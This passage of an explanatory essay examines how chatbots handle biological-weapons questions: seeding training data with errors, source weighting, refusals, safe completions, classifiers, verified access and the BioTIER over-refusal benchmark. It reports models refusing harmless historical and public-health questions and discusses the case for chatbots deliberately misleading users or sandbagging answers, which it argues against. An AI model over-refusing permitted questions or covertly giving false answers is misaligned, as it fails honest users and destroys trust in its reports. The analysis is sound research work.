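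Users can check a chatbot's answers against other sources, but some do this better than others. Rodriguez could fairly cite the trials in which novices struggled with bad advice, but an expert would be more likely to notice the errors. Anyone could also compare a chatbot trained on planted errors with one from another company and check the points where they disagree. Planting errors would therefore work best against the people who were least likely to succeed anyway, unless every developer planted the same ones.

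A model seeded with errors could also corrupt the scientific literature. If scientists relied on those errors, as some did on the fake bixonimania preprints, the errors could end up in papers, where other companies' models would learn them. There is also the question of whether a developer may mislead its users at all.

### Keeping other people's falsehoods out

Most people who ask about biological weapons need a chatbot that handles false sources well, and seeding works against that. Filtering is also the wrong approach in history and politics, because a chatbot that had never read the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk could not recognise it when a user repeated it. It needs to learn both the account and that Soviet officials made it up.

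Developers can put a quality label at the start of each training document, and later ask the model to write as if continuing a good one. Chen and colleagues reject this method for dangerous knowledge because the model still learns what the labeled documents contain, but that is an advantage when the documents contain false accusations.

Developers can also give documents different weights. Of the six documents about Sverdlovsk, five end with "meat" and one with "leak", so training on them with equal weights leads the model to give "meat" a probability *p* of 5/6. If a developer finds that the five copy one press release, it can count each at a fifth of its normal weight. The total penalty becomes −5 × (1/5) log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 1/2. If the developer also counts the "leak" document three times because it reports an independent investigation, *p* falls to 1/4.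 In general, the model gives each account a probability equal to its share of the total weight.

The judgements behind the arithmetic are the hard part. Removing duplicates does not catch a false story told in many different forms, and Slocum and colleagues found that variety is a large part of what makes a model adopt a planted claim. They also cite earlier work suggesting that models favour claims that occur often or seem to come from trustworthy sources. Weighting by reputation can also go wrong. In 1988 it would have favoured the meat account, because Meselson had endorsed it.

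Tracing starts with an answer and works back to the training text behind it. Influence functions estimate how much a model's output would change if a particular training passage had counted for more or less. Rathi and Radford cite research showing that this influence varies considerably from token to token within one document. A developer could in principle use the method to find the pages that led a chatbot to repeat a false accusation, then lower their weight or label them. Chen and colleagues suggest using influence functions to find harmful documents, but did not try this use.

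Retracted papers should be the easiest case, because journals publish the retractions. A developer could match its training data against a list of retracted papers and add a note to each one. It would also have to add a note to every passage that cites a retracted paper, since few of those passages mention the retraction. No developer appears to have published a test of this.

Wang and colleagues found that their machine-written documents taught models about true recent events as well as real articles did, and sometimes better. The same technique used to plant falsehoods could therefore teach a model about corrections that come out after its training, such as a retraction or the findings of an investigation. Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that this would not always repair the earlier damage.

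## Should a chatbot refuse, answer in part, or mislead?

Besides shaping what a model learns, developers have to decide how a chatbot should respond to questions that touch on biological weapons. The table lists five possible responses. Developers combine the first four, but none of them appears to use the fifth, though some researchers have argued for it.

| Response | What the user gets | What an honest user loses | Where it may fail against an attacker |
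|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the chatbot won't help | The whole answer | It shows him that he should look elsewhere |
| Partial answer | General information without the dangerous detail | The detail | The model may misjudge what is dangerous |
| Block by a separate classifier | A notice, or no answer | Harmless answers that resemble harmful ones | The classifier misses some requests |
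| Fuller access after a check | A full answer, for approved people | Time, or any access at all without an institution | A real scientist may have bad intentions |
| Deliberately wrong answer | A confident answer that looks genuine | The truth, without knowing it | He may check it against another source |

### Refusals and partial answers

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it when it declines requests that look harmful. This works well when someone announces a plan to hurt people. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this training leads a model to judge the user's apparent intent instead of the danger in its own answer. People can get round refusals, and because intent is especially hard to read in biology, a developer that relies on them must either turn away many honest users or let some dangerous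 detail through.

In GPT-5, OpenAI used an alternative called safe completion, in which the model answers as fully as the safety policy allows. The policy's test is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A journalist who asks what the treaty forbids should get a full answer, while a researcher who wants help with a failing experiment on a dangerous organism might get only general principles.

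In the first of two training stages, the model learns from examples to consult the written policy and then answer directly, give general guidance without working detail, or politely refuse with a reason and some alternatives. It should refuse a user who has expressed a clear intent to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

In the second stage, automated graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for both safety and helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores. Suppose someone asks a question that would be dangerous to answer completely. The scores in this example are made up.

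| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and dangerous | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General, but with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| General, with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The model therefore learns to prefer the last answer. Multiplying the scores matters because if OpenAI had added them, the dangerous answer would have earned 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. But neither score, as the paper defines it, measures whether the answer is true. A general answer that repeats a published falsehood would still earn 0.6 if the helpfulness grader didn't detect the error.

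Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some that only sounded dangerous. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was as safe as the one trained on refusals, and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was also safer and more helpful than the older o3, but those models differ in many other ways. A grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers and 42.7% of o3's.

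OpenAI was testing its own method, mostly with AI models as graders. The helpfulness scale also favours the new approach by design. A bare refusal scores 1, and a response that offers safety education but no direct help scores 2, so a model can gain a point without telling users anything they asked for. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provide better evidence. They compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing of all kinds. Between the matched models, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal model's.

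*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on adding explanations and safer alternatives to refusals, and proposes a method that keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

### Classifiers and verified access

A classifier is a separate program that checks the question, the answer or both, and stops the exchange if it detects something dangerous. It doesn't rely on the chatbot to recognise the danger, and a company can change it without retraining the model. Its main drawback is that it can block harmless questions, since very few people who ask about biology are planning an attack.

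Suppose a classifier reads 100,000 biology questions, and 10 of them come from people who mean harm. It blocks nine of those 10 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It has then blocked about 1,000 honest people and nine dangerous ones, so more than 99% of the people it blocks are honest. If the developer cuts the false alarms to 0.1%, the classifier still blocks about 100 honest people, who make up over 90% of the total. Nobody knows the real proportion of attackers, but it is probably much lower than one in 10,000.

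Verified access is meant to reduce this drawback. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio study, divides biological questions into three groups. It recommends that chatbots answer a narrow group of questions, those with the greatest potential for catastrophe, only for specially vetted people who test safeguards. Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them could also get answers to a second group, about ordinary dual-use research. Everyone could get answers to the remaining questions.

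The paper lists several obstacles to vetting users. Scientists may share their logins, impostors may pass the check, and institutions differ in how closely they supervise people. A check can also confirm someone's identity without showing what they intend. Anthropic's offer of its Mythos models to approved biomedical organisations is an early version of such a scheme. Scientists who work alone, or in countries where few institutions qualify, would probably find these schemes hardest to join.

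An ordinary chatbot can't verify that a user is a scientist, because anybody can claim to be one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a public description of how the company wants its general-access models to behave, says Claude should withhold content that would give real help to someone seeking to make a biological weapon. This applies even when the user is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of helping an attacker by mistake is too high. Anthropic therefore accepts that Claude will turn away some honest people.

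### How often chatbots refuse too much or too little

BioTIER is a benchmark that measures both mistakes. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, and each question went through three rounds of review and needed unanimous approval. Chatbots should refuse 398 of them when the general public asks, including 249 from the most dangerous group and 149 from dual-use research. They should answer the other 144, of which 60 are harmless questions close to the boundary, on subjects such as epidemiology, vaccines, and the history and diplomacy of weapons programmes.

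Marshall and colleagues put every question to 52 models 10 times, with no web access and no follow-up. Unless a filter had blocked the answer, three small AI models voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for. They were unanimous about 96% of the time. A vague answer in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal. A safe completion therefore earns full credit on dangerous questions but counts as a failure on harmless ones, which is a sensible way to score it.

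Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions, and all the open-weight models fell in the lower half of that range. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The few that refused too many of these were mostly the ones best at refusing dangerous questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the dangerous questions and lowest on the harmless ones, at 76.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the dangerous questions and answered 78.7% of the harmless ones.

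Sonnet 4.6's 76.3% average means it failed to answer about 34 of the 144 harmless questions. These clustered near the boundary, so the failures affect some users more than others. If all 34 were among the 60 boundary questions, it failed to answer more than half of the questions that historians, arms-control analysts and public-health workers are most likely to ask. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

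Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again on 2 July 2026. Three had changed a great deal.

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first test | Dangerous questions refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

In the same period, none of the four models' scores on the harmless questions changed by more than about two points. Gemini's improvement apparently came from a filter outside the model, since the share of its refusals made by such a filter went from none to nearly all. That is good evidence that a developer can block many more dangerous questions without blocking more harmless ones, at least when the refusal rate starts low. It is less clear whether the same is true for a model that already refuses 95% of dangerous questions. The falls in Grok's and GPT-5.5's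 refusal rates show that a published rate can be out of date within weeks.

AI companies helped fund BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no role in the questions or the analysis. A more important limit is that the benchmark records whether a model answers but not whether the answer is right. The researchers acknowledge that giving slightly wrong information differs from giving accurate guidance, and they plan to score answer quality later. For now, a model that answered every dangerous question with a convincing falsehood would probably score very badly on BioTIER, because the falsehood would look like the information requested.

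### The case for misleading answers

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, argue in the discussion of their computer-based trial with novices that a convincing falsehood may protect people better than a refusal. A refusal is easy to recognise as a safeguard, so a determined person will look for another route. A plausible wrong answer may leave him confident and send him down a dead end, "potentially offering a stronger deterrent in practice".

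They write that they "observe" this, but their experiment compared chatbots with the internet alone and did not test it. Nobody received deliberately wrong answers, and no group received only refusals. Participants with chatbots must have met some accidental errors and some refusals, but the paper does not compare what people did after each. Its data on refusals are also doubtful, because an automated analysis of participants' notes recorded a chatbot refusal for 24.7% of the people with chatbots and 22.1% of the people without them.

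The claim is therefore a hypothesis that came out of the trial. It is plausible because novices in both this trial and the laboratory one seem to have missed many of the chatbots' accidental errors. But in the computer-based trial, chatbots still helped people overall despite those errors.

The best argument for misleading is that a biological attack could kill so many people that even a small reduction in the chance of one might justify misinforming some honest users. Misleading might also waste an attacker's money and time, whereas a refusal delays him only a few seconds. And falsehoods that developers plant during training can remain even after a user gets past the refusals.

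The main objection to misleading users is that safeguards flag honest people by mistake. In the classifier example, about 1,000 honest people and nine dangerous ones triggered the safeguard. If the chatbot refuses, the honest people know they did not get an answer. If it misleads them, they receive false information about biology and have no reason to look further. Some of them work in laboratories, where a wrong instruction can cause an accident.

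If refusals stop five of the nine dangerous people and falsehoods stop seven, misleading users stops two more people but gives honest users 1,000 false answers. Whether that is justified depends on how dangerous those two people are and on whether falsehoods do stop more people than refusals, which nobody has measured. Misleading only people who openly say they want to kill would limit the harm, but it would miss careful attackers, and the people it caught would be the easiest to refuse and report.

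A confident falsehood might also encourage an attack by making the work look achievable, a worry Sandbrink raised about helpful assistants. The American deception of Soviet intelligence may have backfired similarly by encouraging Moscow to expand its own programme. A person who follows wrong instructions may still hurt himself or others.

Finally, the policy works only while people don't know about it. Once people knew that chatbots sometimes lie about dangerous biology, a serious attacker would check every answer elsewhere, much as he would look elsewhere after a refusal. Everyone else would have a reason to doubt true answers. During an outbreak, someone whom a chatbot correctly told to seek treatment at once might delay because they suspected the answer was false.

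The case against misleading users is stronger on present evidence, because the harm to honest users is fairly predictable while the extra protection is a guess. Marshall and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, recommend refusals, filtered training data and verified access.

### What developers have promised

Developers have also published rules that are hard to reconcile with deliberate falsehoods. Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). It allows Claude to decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons. But Claude has to make clear that it isn't fully helping, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response", which means giving a worse answer on purpose while implying that it is the best available. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a transparent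 conscientious objector".

Under these rules, Claude should say plainly when an answer is partial. It should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues regard this disclosure as the weakness of refusals because it also reaches attackers, but Anthropic wants it for the sake of other users. A refusal can't inform scientists without also informing attackers unless the developer can already tell them apart.

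The company justifies such strict honesty by arguing that, as AI systems become more capable and influential, "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us". Mowshowitz, who quotes this argument in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, approves, but he also discusses where the honesty rules should allow exceptions, such as harmless jokes.

The constitution is written for general-access models, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. It describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and the company warns that Claude may not always do so. The rule against sandbagging covers knowingly giving a poor answer. A model trained on false documents might repeat an error unknowingly, in which case the company would be deceiving the user. That would go against the purpose of the rule, if not its wording.

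OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also has a default rule against misleading users. Safe-completion training is consistent with this rule because its helpfulness score gives credit for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". In the paper's main example, GPT-5's answer states which details it will not give, then offers alternatives. Both companies can change their rules, but a company that publicly kept this rule while secretly training its chatbot to mislead would be deceiving all its users, as well as the few it was trying to stop.

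### A model answer to a disputed question

Most people who ask about biological weapons have questions that call for none of these restrictions. For example, someone might ask what caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. This is a historical question, and BioTIER's harmless set includes similar ones. A good answer could read as follows.

> Anthrax spores that escaped from a military facility in the city almost certainly caused the outbreak. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for more than ten years, and some Russian officials still do. The best evidence for the leak is a 1994 study in *Science* by Matthew Meselson and colleagues. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the facility to the edge of the city, and that livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before people fell ill. Meat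 sold at scattered markets would not produce that pattern. Tissue samples kept by Russian pathologists also showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said publicly that the military was responsible. The meat account was believable because animals near the city did die of anthrax, but the several Soviet publications that repeated it all relied on the government. The 1994 study does not show whether the facility was making weapons or doing defensive research. Soviet doctors reported 64 deaths, but the true number may differ because the authorities reportedly destroyed records.

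The answer begins with the verdict and names both accounts without presenting them as equals. It explains why the map of victims is stronger evidence than several Soviet articles that share one origin. It also separates what is nearly certain from what is still open, so a reader knows which parts to check, and it cites a study the reader can find.

The other responses would serve this reader worse. A refusal would send him to a search engine, where the meat account still circulates. A partial answer that mentioned "conflicting reports" would suggest that the question is open when it is close to settled. The obvious way to mislead him would be to repeat the Soviet government's false claim about the meat.

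The chatbot should give the same account when a user asks a leading question, such as why Soviet inspectors missed the infected meat. If the user then asked for technical details of the work inside the facility, the chatbot could openly decline to give them, and the rest of its answer would still be true.
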